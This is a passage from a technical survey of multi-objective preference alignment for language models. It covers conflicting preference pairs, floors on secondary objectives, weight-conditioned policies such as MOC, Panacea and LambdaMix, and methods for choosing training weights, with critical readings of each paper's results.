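How much damage conflicts do depends on the method. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment* gives results for examples on which helpfulness and honesty labels disagree:

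| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary DPO on both objectives | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| MODPO | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| DPO soups | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| One network with a separate output head per objective | 0.61 | 0.35 |

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) attributes the steep drop in scores to ordinary DPO forcing contradictory signals into the same parameters. But if the signals had only canceled out, the model would have stayed near its starting scores. The drop suggests another problem, perhaps DPO's tendency to move probability to responses outside the preference pairs.

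### Replacing conflicting pairs

Li and colleagues propose to generate a new response that beats both of the originals. Their method, SIPO, starts by training one DPO model per objective and then works as follows:

1. For each conflicting pair, generate new responses to the prompt at six preference vectors. A decoding method called MOD combines the models' next-token scores according to the weights.
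2. Have the model write a short critique of each response and revise it.
3. Score the results with the DPO models and with weighted averages of their parameters. Keep a response only if every one of these scores is higher than for both originals. If several pass, take the one with the highest average.
4. Train each DPO model to prefer the new response to both originals, with an extra term that keeps the new response likely.

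Li and colleagues call the new responses Pareto-optimal, but the filter instead requires a response to score above 1 on both objectives before it can replace the pair of A and B. A response at (0.9, 0.9) would fail, even though it is far better than any mixture of A and B. For some requests, such as the one about becoming a serial killer, no response is likely to pass an accurate filter.

The actual filter was less strict than this. Li and colleagues used 2,500 conflicting pairs from BeaverTails and obtained 2,102 new responses. Separate reward models scored the new responses as much more harmless than the originals but 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful original. One possible reason is that the printed formula for the filter's scores omits the reference model. If the code does the same, the filter partly measures how probable a text is under the models, which favors text they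 generated. On HelpSteer, however, the new responses beat both originals, by 6% on correctness and 27% on verbosity.

SIPO produced better Pareto fronts than MODPO, DPO soups, loss weighting and MOD on both datasets. Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness on BeaverTails. Removing the filter hurt results more than removing the revision step, and on HelpSteer it put the front below MOD's at some weights.

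In a control experiment, Li and colleagues applied SIPO to pairs whose preference labels agreed. It brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD. This makes it less likely that SIPO's gains on conflicting pairs came mostly from longer training and fresh responses. The researchers tested only two objectives at a time, on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and generated new responses only once because of the cost.

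### Filtering for agreement

A developer can build a dataset without conflicting pairs instead of repairing them. In *Reward Consistency* (2025), Xu, Tong and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. Their method samples responses, scores them with reward models and builds a new preference dataset from the consistent pairs.

This condition is easier to meet than SIPO's because the preferred response has to beat only one other response. No pair among A, B and C is consistent. If the model also samples D = (0.6, 0.6), then D and C form a consistent pair, although D would fail SIPO's test against A and B.

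For helpfulness and harmlessness, the 2025 version of the paper reports an average improvement of 13.37% in the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate over training on the original data. This helps a developer who wants one good model. But the filter removes the pairs through which the weights affect training, so under loss weighting, a sweep over the weights would give nearly the same model each time instead of a Pareto front.

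Even for a single model, filtering may discard useful data. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests a method that chooses which pairs to label on a fixed budget. A variant that skipped conflicting pairs and used the same budget on agreeing ones had a lower average reward in all nine settings. The difference was clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The method selected pairs, including the conflicting ones, for their expected informativeness, whereas Li and colleagues varied the share of conflicts without such selection. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a developer should judge conflicting pairs by how much information they add instead of removing them all.

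### Floors on the secondary objectives

A floor lets the developer specify an acceptable result instead of an exchange rate. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean to a user. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective and requires a minimum level on each of the others:

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to } P_k(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b_k \text{ for } k \ge 2$$

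Here $P_k(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the model's win rate on objective $k$ against μ, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. MOPO gives each floor a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which rises while the model is below the floor and falls toward zero while it is above. For given multipliers, the optimal policy has the same form as $\pi_w$, with win rates in place of rewards, a weight of 1 on the primary objective and $\lambda_k$ on each of the others. A floor is therefore useful for the same reason as nonlinear rules on averages: it can make a trade-off easier to find. If we instead set a floor of 0.4 on the average harmlessness reward in the running example, with β = 0.1, the multiplier settles at 0.96 and the policy earns (0.59, 0.40). Among weighted sums with the same β, weights of (0.5, 0.5) give a harmlessness of 0.48 and weights of (0.6, 0.4) give 0.15, so a sweep in steps of 0.1 skips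 this region.

Agnihotri and colleagues make the stronger claim that existing approaches miss large parts of the front. Their evidence is a toy problem in which prompts $x$ and responses $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. In one version, the rewards for $x = 0$ are $y^2$ and $-\log(1+y)$. A weighted sum selects only $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, while a floor on the second reward can select $y = 0.5$, which scores (0.25, −0.41). But a policy that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability averages (0.5, −0.35), which is better on both rewards. So $y = 0.5$, like response C, is on the front only if the policy may not randomize.

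MOPO trains a model toward the optimal policy by increasing the log-probability of each response in the dataset in proportion to how much more likely that policy would make it. It applies the floor to a conservative estimate of the win rate because an estimate from finite data may be too high.

Nobody knows in advance which floors are achievable, so MOPO periodically resets each floor to a fixed fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. It also replaces the reference model with that earlier version. With a fraction of 0.9, the secondary objective could in principle drop by 10% at each reset. Because the reference model changes, the KL penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model.

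Agnihotri and colleagues traced fronts by varying the floor on one secondary objective. They also trained Zephyr-7B on three objectives at once. The baselines included RiC, which puts target rewards in the prompt, and PARM, a single model that takes preference weights as input:

| Method | Helpful | Humor | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
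| DPO on agreeing pairs only | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MOPO dominates every method here except PARM, which was more harmless. With the small phi-1.5 model and two objectives, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24. That difference is within one standard deviation over five runs. DPO trained only on pairs whose labels agree did worse than MOPO in both comparisons, which is further evidence against dropping pairs with conflicting labels.

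### Predicting whether two objectives conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether a developer can tell before training if one model will improve on two objectives together. They tested two measurements that take little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite order. The second is the correlation between the reward model ArmoRM's scores for the two objectives, computed on the reference model's answers to 400 prompts. A positive correlation means answers that are good on one objective tend to be good on the other.

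They then trained MODPO models at five or six weights for each of seven pairs of objectives, all of which included helpfulness. Four pairs came from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings. For verbosity, they trained once toward longer answers and once toward shorter ones. The table shows the weights at which both objectives improved on the reference model. The last column compares only average scores, from a second test in which the same models generated text with a repetition penalty.

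| Second objective | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Both improved | Both higher with repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer* | | | | |
| Correctness | 0.027 | 0.98 | All weights | All weights |
| Coherence | 0.067 | 0.91 | All weights | All weights |
| Complexity | 0.202 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 | All weights |
| Longer answers | 0.226 | −0.16 | Only 0.9 | All weights |
| Shorter answers | 0.774 | 0.16 | None | None |
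| *UltraFeedback* | | | | |
| Instruction-following | 0.164 | 0.88 | None | All weights |
| Honesty | 0.181 | 0.85 | None | All weights |
| Truthfulness | 0.192 | 0.81 | None | None |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the outcome well. Correctness and coherence had low conflict and high correlation, and both objectives improved at every weight. Shorter answers had the highest conflict rate and clearly traded off against helpfulness.

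On UltraFeedback, the measurements predicted that both objectives would improve, but every model scored below the reference model on the second objective. Some models wrote more than 900 words per answer, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word phrase. With repetition control, the answers became less than half as long on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while HelpSteer scores barely changed.

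Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that length and repetition confounded the UltraFeedback scores. They can't tell whether ArmoRM is biased against repetition or the new answers are better, because the new decoding also changed the content. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings may correlate more strongly with length than human ratings do, and that HelpSteer avoids some of this problem by rating verbosity separately.

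The last column also weakens the positive result for HelpSteer. With repetition control, the objectives for complexity and longer answers both improved along with helpfulness at every weight, despite correlations near zero. A conflict rate below one half would have predicted every outcome in that column except truthfulness, while the correlations would have mispredicted several. This pattern comes from eight settings with one training seed each, on two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B. The gains in honesty are only 0.013 to 0.018 and may be noise.

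### Real trade-offs and artifacts

A model can improve on the reference model in both objectives even when the objectives trade off against each other. In the running example, the two objectives conflict sharply, but the even mixture of A and B still improves on the reference model's (0.47, 0.47) because the reference model is below the front. To find out whether there is a trade-off, a developer has to compare the trained models with each other.

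By that test, correctness and helpfulness don't trade off in Tsoi and Dönmez's experiment, because the model with a helpfulness weight of 0.1 scored highest on both (0.702 for helpfulness and 0.706 for correctness). Truthfulness and helpfulness didn't trade off under ordinary decoding either. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered truthfulness from 0.507 to 0.419 and also lowered helpfulness, which suggests a problem with training or scoring. With repetition control, there was a small trade-off between weights of 0.1 and 0.6, where helpfulness rose by 0.010 and truthfulness fell by 0.016.

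The result was different for helpfulness and brevity. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.8 increased helpfulness from 0.573 to 0.696 and verbosity from 0.282 to 0.520, and the pattern held with repetition control. This trade-off is more likely to be real because it persisted when decoding changed. A second evaluator would be a stronger check, since ArmoRM's training data included both datasets.

A high conflict rate is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because it describes only the responses in the dataset. If annotators compare a detailed but inaccurate answer with a brief, accurate one, detail and accuracy conflict on that pair, but another answer could be both detailed and accurate. The trade-off is real to the extent that the model can't learn to write responses that do well on both objectives.

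Conflicts during reinforcement learning give some indication of this, because the model keeps producing new responses. In *GD²PO*'s experiments, conflicts between rewards for tool use faded quickly for some models and lasted longer or peaked later for others. Conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training.

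## One model that takes the weights as input

A sweep with MORLHF or MODPO produces a separate model for every preference vector. A conditioned policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w)$ replaces them with one model that receives the preference vector $w$ along with the prompt. The training code draws preference vectors from a distribution $\mathcal{W}$ and maximizes the average of the weighted objectives:

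$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathcal{W}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[w \cdot r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weights $w$ on the model's rewards are also an input to the model. After training, a user can get a different trade-off just by changing $w$.

### How one network can serve many weights

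For a fixed $w$, the expression in brackets is the ordinary MORLHF objective, whose optimum is $\pi_w$. A network that can represent $\pi_w$ for every $w$ can maximize all of these objectives without sacrificing one user's trade-off for another's. This may not take much capacity, because $\log \pi_w$ is linear in the weights apart from a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. A network that has learned one score per objective for each response can therefore produce the optimum for any preference vector. In the running example, the six numbers in the reward vectors of A, B and C are enough. A language model has a harder task because it outputs probabilities for single tokens, which depend on all the ways the response could continue and aren't linear in the weights. A smaller β makes the task even harder, since behavior changes more abruptly with the weights.

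In principle, the conditioned model can't outperform separate models trained for each set of preferences. A separate network of the same capacity could copy the conditioned model's behavior at one preference vector, so if training finds the optimum, the separate network does at least as well there. The conditioned model does worse when it can't represent all the policies it needs, and the distribution of preference weights used in training then determines which trade-offs it handles worst.

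In the worst case, the model ignores $w$. The weighted reward is linear in $w$, so the best such model is the optimum for the average preference vector. With β = 0.1 and weights drawn evenly from the simplex, its average objective in the running example is 0.48, compared with 0.65 for the exact conditioned policy. The model has to learn this difference from noisy samples, and the difference is small when the objectives hardly conflict.

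### Weights in the prompt

Writing the weights into the prompt requires no change to the network. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this with Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), which represents a preference as a direction, given by a unit vector $v$ whose entries may be negative. With helpfulness and verbosity as the objectives, $v$ = (0.8, −0.6) represents a preference for helpful but short answers. This corresponds to weights of 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity, rescaled to sum to 1.

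DPA trains with rejection sampling instead of PPO. One round has four steps:

1. For each prompt, draw five directions and write each into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model.
2. Sample 16 responses for each direction from the previous round's model.
3. Score the responses with the reward models and keep the one with the highest $v \cdot r$.
4. Fine-tune a model to imitate the responses kept, with their directions in the system prompt.

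Wang and colleagues ran four rounds with Mistral-7B. For the first round they needed a model that could already vary its answers on request, so they trained one with SteerLM. Like Rewards-in-Context (RiC), SteerLM puts target reward scores in the prompt, so a user can ask for a combination of scores that no response achieves, such as those of a very helpful but very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. Weights avoid this problem because some response is always best for a given set of them.

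Rejection sampling uses only which response ranks first. In the running example, 16 responses from the reference model have a 99.8% chance of including A, so A ranks first at weights of both (0.51, 0.49) and (0.9, 0.1). The trained model would switch abruptly at equal weights from refusals to full answers. Averages over many prompts can still change gradually, because different prompts switch at different weights.

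MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2025, shares this property. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model receives the weights in the prompt and generates two responses. The one with the higher weighted reward becomes the preferred response in an ordinary DPO loss, and the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the loss. If the model produces C = (0.4, 0.4) and a better answer at (0.6, 0.6), the better answer is preferred under any weights, so the pair doesn't train the model to follow them. The labels depend on the weights only if the model already produces pairs in which each response is better on a different objective.

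Multi-Objective Control (MOC), from He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, adds a term that explicitly rewards following the weights. The prompt begins with a marker and a number for each objective, and PPO maximizes

$$c_1\; w \cdot J \;-\; c_2 \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{M}\big\|\bar r - w\big\|^2 - \phi\Big)$$

where $J$ contains the RLHF objective for each reward and $\bar r$ is the average of the normalized reward vectors. The penalty applies when the mean squared difference between the rewards and the weights exceeds a tolerance φ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. MOC chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a two-term version of the min-norm problem from MGDA. Like PAMA, it solves this problem with advantages instead of full gradients, so it needs only one backward pass.

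The penalty makes the weights in MOC partly exchange rates and partly targets. In the running example, suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and no normalization is needed. A policy that always gives A has a mean squared difference of 0.16, so the penalty pulls it toward a mixture with rewards of (0.6, 0.4). At (0.8, 0.2) the mean squared difference is 0.04, which is within the tolerance.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who divides 200 steps between fishing and gathering wood. MOC's solutions lie close to the requested ratios, while PPO on a weighted sum spends almost all the steps on one activity. The two rewards always add up to about 100, so, as with A and B, spending all the time on one activity is correct for any unequal weights, although He and colleagues present PPO's result as a failure to follow the preferences.

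Rewards for language have no natural scale, so MOC normalizes each one so that an average response scores 1 and a response two standard deviations below average scores 0. On this scale, a weight of 0.5 sets a target one standard deviation below the running average, and even a weight of 1 sets the target only at the average. The penalty therefore separates the trade-offs largely by holding down the objectives with low weights, and improvement has to come from the weighted reward.

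### Weights in the parameters

The other option is to let the weights change the network itself. Most methods of this kind build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's original matrices and learns a small addition to it, made from two thin matrices. Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, writes this addition as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column and a row, and uses the preference weights as the coefficients of some of them:

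$$W(w) = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, u_{k+m} v_{k+m}^\top$$

Here $W_0$ is one of the model's original matrices. The first sum contains $k$ = 8 pieces that are the same for all preferences, and the second contains one piece per objective. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a preference vector at random from the simplex.
2. Insert it into the formula above for every adapted matrix.
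3. Compute each objective for the resulting model, using RLHF, DPO or an imitation loss, and combine the results according to $w$.
4. Update the columns, the rows, the coefficients $\sigma_i$ and the scaling factor $s$ by gradient descent.

The scaling factor is necessary because the learned coefficients typically lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled weights between 0 and 1 could overwhelm them. Each matrix has its own learned $s$. When Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a fixed value, the fronts were much worse for every value they tried, from 1 down to 0.00001.

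Conditional Language Policy (CLP), a 2024 framework by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues, can take the weights either in the prompt or as coefficients that combine learned parameters. HyperDPO, also from 2024, passes the weights through a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another network. Zhong and colleagues had considered using a hypernetwork to generate the whole model but rejected the idea because even a small adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters contains nearly 20 million numbers.

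Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective a complete adapter of its own. In their method, LambdaMix, the matrices are

$$W(w) = W_0 + c \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, B_m A_m$$

where $c$ is a constant and $B_m A_m$ is the adapter for objective $m$, made of eight column-row pieces. The mixed model generates a group of responses, GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, and the same $w$ weights the normalized rewards in the update. The adapters train together, so a response generated with equal weights updates both of them, and each learns from all the rewards. Methods that interpolate between separately trained experts give their adapters no such practice in working together.

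### Quality of the fronts

Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with their own versions of earlier methods on four models. The table shows the results for helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers evaluated each conditioned model at 11 preference vectors, in steps of 0.1. Each range is the highest average score minus the lowest. A wrong step is one where an objective's weight rises but its score falls.

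| Method | Hypervolume | Range, helpful | Range, harmless | Wrong steps out of 10 (helpful, harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 |
| CLP, weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 |
| MOC | 0.710 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6, 4 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5, 5 |
| Interpolation between two experts | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 3, 1 |
| Five separate GDPO models | 0.741 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1, 1 (out of 4) |
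| Before training | 0.685 | – | – | – |

At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both objectives than any of the separately trained models, even though each of them had as large a training budget as LambdaMix. The likely reason is that the separate runs stopped short of their optimum, as with Panacea's lead over separate MORLHF runs. A control that always mixed the two adapters equally reached a hypervolume of 0.820, so about 60% of LambdaMix's lead over the separate models doesn't come from conditioning. That part may come from the extra adapter or its initialization.

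LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models for this task. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between trained experts did better, scoring 0.784 to LambdaMix's 0.763. In a second task, the models solved grade-school math problems while obeying constraints such as a limit of 40 words or a ban on commas. LambdaMix again led on the Qwen models and came second to expert routing on Olmo.

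The third task was to rewrite online comments so that they kept their wording but revealed less about the writer's age, job or other attributes. With Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.386, below Panacea's 0.395. Removing GDPO's separate normalization of the rewards raised LambdaMix's hypervolume to 0.438, the best result for that model. The test set had only 111 comments, so one comment changes the privacy score by almost a percentage point.

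In their own experiments, He and colleagues trained MOC on Llama-2-7B with 11 preference vectors. The table gives hypervolume first and Kendall's tau second. Tau measures how closely the order of the trade-offs matches the order of the weights, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of several expert models, one for each objective.

| Objectives | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
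|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor and helpfulness | 14.18 / 1.00 | 6.69 / 0.78 | 6.77 / 1.00 | 6.10 / 1.00 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 / 1.00 | 9.26 / 0.91 | 9.05 / 1.00 | 8.91 / 0.96 |

MOC's lead is large for humor and modest for harmlessness. MORLHF had only five preference vectors, which somewhat limits its hypervolume. MODPO scored 3.75 in a further comparison, but that comparison is not very informative because MODPO had a single model at equal weights, while the other methods had a whole front.

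The scores came from reward models, and the sample responses are less convincing than the scores. When a user asked how to get close to a crocodile, MOC with equal weights on humor and helpfulness recommended enchantments and leather armor. This response, which He and colleagues present as a balance of humor and usefulness, is useless to someone near a real crocodile.

Panacea's results in the original paper were also much better than in the later comparison. On helpfulness and harmlessness with RLHF, its hypervolume was 915 on one Llama model and 840 on another, compared with 517 and 519 for Rewarded Soups. With DPO, its hypervolumes were 0.322 and 0.337, only slightly above the 0.319 and 0.318 of Rewarded Soups.

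Zhong and colleagues tested up to ten objectives, such as humor, formality, creativity and sycophancy, by training models to imitate texts that Llama 3 had written in each style. With ten objectives, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12 and that of Rewarded Soups was 0.01, which they call an order-of-magnitude improvement. Hypervolume multiplies lengths, however, so moderate differences per objective grow quickly as objectives are added. A ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 0.12 has sides of 0.81, and one with a volume of 0.01 has sides of 0.63. With three objectives, the corresponding sides are 0.79 and 0.66, so the advantage per objective grew far less than the ratio of the volumes.

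DPA's Pareto front improved with every round and dominated Zephyr-β, a DPO model trained from the same checkpoint on the same dataset. These scores came from the reward model that selected the training responses. When GPT-4-turbo judged the answers instead, DPA was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two evaluators have different preferences.

### Does the output follow the weights?

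A model can have a good Pareto front and still be hard to steer. If scores varied at random between neighboring weight settings, about half of the steps from one setting to the next would go in the wrong direction. In the Qwen3.5-9B comparison, five of ten steps went in the wrong direction on each objective for Panacea, and six on one objective and four on the other for MOC, so changing the weights had no reliable effect with either method. Their hypervolumes were higher than the untrained model's only because training had improved the model a little at every setting.

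LambdaMix did best on this test too, most clearly on the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance with the constraints fell from 98% to 75%, with neither score moving in the wrong direction at any step. The widest range of accuracy among the four conditioned baselines was 7 points. LambdaMix was less consistent on helpfulness and harmlessness with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where harmlessness moved in the wrong direction at three steps.

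The order holds for averages but not for every response. Karouzos and Aletras give an example in which LambdaMix was asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With equal weights, it explained how sellers create a false sense of scarcity, and with all the weight on helpfulness, it described misleading original prices. The helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 and then 8.0, but the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

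Kendall's tau can make control look better than it is, because it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Eleven nearly identical outcomes get a perfect score if they are in the right order. Five outcomes are also easier to put in order than eleven, which helped MORLHF. Reporting the range alongside the order, as Karouzos and Aletras do, avoids the first problem.

Order is harder to maintain with more objectives. When He and colleagues trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor together, MOC's tau was 0.83, 0.51 and 0.65 for the three objectives, while RiC's was between 0.23 and 0.43.

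### New weights

A user may ask for weights that never occurred in training. In tests by He and colleagues on four groups of random preference vectors, MOC had a tau of 1.00 in every group for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. The test is easy with two objectives because MOC had trained on weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so no new weight was more than 0.05 away from one used in training.

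LambdaMix includes a harder version of this test, although the paper doesn't present it as one. Its training schedule cycles through four preference vectors: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. All four start at equal weights and then move apart. By the schedule's formula, the two extreme vectors put more than 90% of the weight on one objective after about 20 of the 500 updates. Settings such as (0.7, 0.3) therefore got little direct training, yet in the best runs their results fell between those of neighboring settings. The architecture helps because an intermediate preference vector always gives an intermediate mixture of the adapters.

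All of these tests use weights that lie between those the model saw in training. DPA would allow a stricter test, because Wang and colleagues trained only on directions that were neutral about length or favored shorter answers. Requesting longer answers, with a direction such as (0.8, 0.6), would show whether the model had learned what the numbers mean.

### Why a model may ignore its weights

One cause is a mismatch between the two roles of $w$. Karouzos and Aletras trained one version of LambdaMix in which the adapter mixture varied but the reward weights stayed equal, and another in which the reward weights varied but the mixture stayed fixed. When they varied the mixture after training, neither version's scores varied by more than 0.18 on helpfulness or harmlessness, compared with almost 2 for the full method. This is expected from the training objective. In the first version, training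 optimizes every mixture for the same reward weights. In the second, the model has no information about which reward weights apply, so training optimizes it for their average.

Even with matching roles, the weighted reward alone may not give enough control. Without its penalty, MOC is ordinary prompt conditioning, and on Qwen2.5-7B its tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56 and its hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. With only the penalty, tau was 0.02, so the control came from combining the reward and the penalty.

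The starting model also matters. Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, and its fronts stayed collapsed for both helpfulness versus harmlessness and helpfulness versus humor. Training for four epochs moved the front forward slightly without spreading it out. They attribute the collapse to this model's responses differing too little for the weights to change the labels. This explanation is plausible, but the result comes from a competing method's paper and doesn't show how MO-ODPO performs in the setting Gupta and colleagues designed it for.

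The same caution applies to the weak results for Panacea and MOC on Qwen3.5-9B. Karouzos and Aletras trained all methods with the same optimization settings, including a learning rate of one millionth. Their version of Panacea starts the scaling factor $s$ at zero, and 500 updates of roughly that size can raise it to only about 0.0005. The weights may have had almost no effect on the network because training was too short. In the rewriting task, the instructions also specified a "balanced operating point" at every setting, which contradicted the weights given at the end of the prompt-conditioned model's prompt.

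Sometimes a model's output changes with the weights at first and then stops changing. On the rewriting task, LambdaMix with Qwen3.6-27B gave the same pair of scores at five of the 11 settings. Karouzos and Aletras always took the most likely next token, so a small change in the adapters may leave the text unchanged. The model was already keeping nearly all of the original wording, so a stronger preference could change little.

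Weights written as a few numbers in the prompt may also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. The experiments with DPA, MOC and LambdaMix's prompt-conditioned baseline don't measure this. Adapters partly avoid the problem because the modified matrices process every token, however far it is from the start of the prompt.

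## Choosing which weights to train on

A developer who trains separate models must choose which preference vectors to train a model for, while one who trains a conditioned policy must choose how often to sample each vector during training. The obvious default, spacing the weights evenly or drawing them uniformly from the simplex, usually produces unevenly spaced outcomes and may leave some trade-offs undertrained.

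### Why even weights give uneven outcomes

In the running example with β = 0.1, moving from weights of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) changes the expected rewards from (0.48, 0.48) to (0.83, 0.15). Moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0) hardly changes them. The table gives the distance between the expected rewards at neighboring weights. By symmetry, the steps where the first weight is below 0.5 have the same lengths.

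| Step in the helpfulness weight | Distance, β = 1 | Distance, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.481 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.048 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.044 | 0.003 |

With β = 0.1, the two weight steps between 0.4 and 0.6 cover 68% of the front, and the six steps below 0.3 and above 0.7 cover only 8%. With β = 1, the steps cover almost equal shares of the front, but the whole front is a third as long.

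Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. For a single prompt and a weight of $w$ on the first objective, the outcome moves at a speed of

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\; \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r_1(x,y) - r_2(x,y)\big]$$

where distance refers to the rewards after subtracting the KL penalty from each. The variance is large when the policy often gives responses that favor different objectives. In the example, it is 0.84 at equal weights and 0.03 at (0.8, 0.2), so the outcome moves about 27 times as fast at equal weights. Lowering β increases the factor in front, but it also makes the policy settle on one response everywhere except near a tie. Nearly all the movement then happens in a narrow range of weights.

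The spacing of outcomes also depends on the curvature of the front. Without a KL penalty, a preference vector selects the point where the slope of the front matches the exchange rate between the objectives. A sharply curved stretch therefore corresponds to a wide range of weights, and a nearly straight stretch to a very narrow one. The front from A to B is exactly straight, so all the points between A and B correspond to equal weights. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, changing the weights would move the outcome only twice as fast at equal weights as at the ends. Averaging over many prompts also makes the spacing more even.

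### Choosing the next run

Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) picks weights one at a time, always choosing the weights at which another run could bring the largest gain. It relies on a simple property of weighted sums. For a fixed policy, the weighted reward is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The best achievable reward at each weight is the upper edge of all these lines, which Roijers and colleagues describe as convex and made of straight pieces. With two objectives, OLS works as follows:

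1. Train one policy at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1).
2. Find the corner weights, where the upper edge of the known policies' lines changes from one policy to the next.
3. Compute an upper bound on the best possible reward at each corner. Because the upper edge is convex, it can't rise above a straight line drawn between two weights that already have an optimal policy.
4. Train at the corner with the largest gap between this bound and the best known policy. Stop when every gap is below a chosen tolerance.

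Suppose the model in the running example could also give a response D = (0.6, 0.6), and ignore the KL penalty. The first two runs find A and B. Their lines cross at equal weights, where each earns 0.5 and the upper bound is 1. The third run uses equal weights and finds D, which earns 0.6. The new corners are at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), where the known policies earn 0.6 and the bound is 0.68. Two more runs, one at each corner, show that nothing better exists, and the search ends.

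Checking the corners is enough because each supported point is optimal for a convex region of weights, and solving the weighted sum at the extreme points of these regions misses no supported point (*Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, 2026). *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a related method, GPI-LS, checks every corner in finitely many iterations if there are finitely many states and actions. A KL-penalized language model has a smooth front with infinitely many supported points, so OLS would need a tolerance to stop.

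The bound in step 3 also requires every run to reach its optimum. If PPO stops short, the bound will be too low, and OLS may skip weights worth training on. OLS also limits parallel training of language models, because each new weight depends on the results of earlier runs.

OLS looks for policies that earn a high weighted reward for any user, which doesn't require varied outcomes. In the running example without D, it would stop with A and B if the third run returned either of them, since no mixture earns more than the better of the two at any weight. A developer who wanted to offer compromises would need a different method.

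### Spreading the outcomes evenly

SURF, the method by Jiang and colleagues, adjusts the weights until neighboring outcomes are about equally far apart. It starts with evenly spaced weights and repeats four steps:

1. Train each model for a short time at its current weights, continuing from its previous parameters.
2. Measure the distances between neighboring outcomes and add them up. This gives an estimate of how much of the front lies below each weight.
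3. Interpolate these values into a smooth curve and blend it with the previous estimate, so that one noisy measurement doesn't move the weights too far.
4. Read off the weights at which the curve reaches equal fractions of the front.

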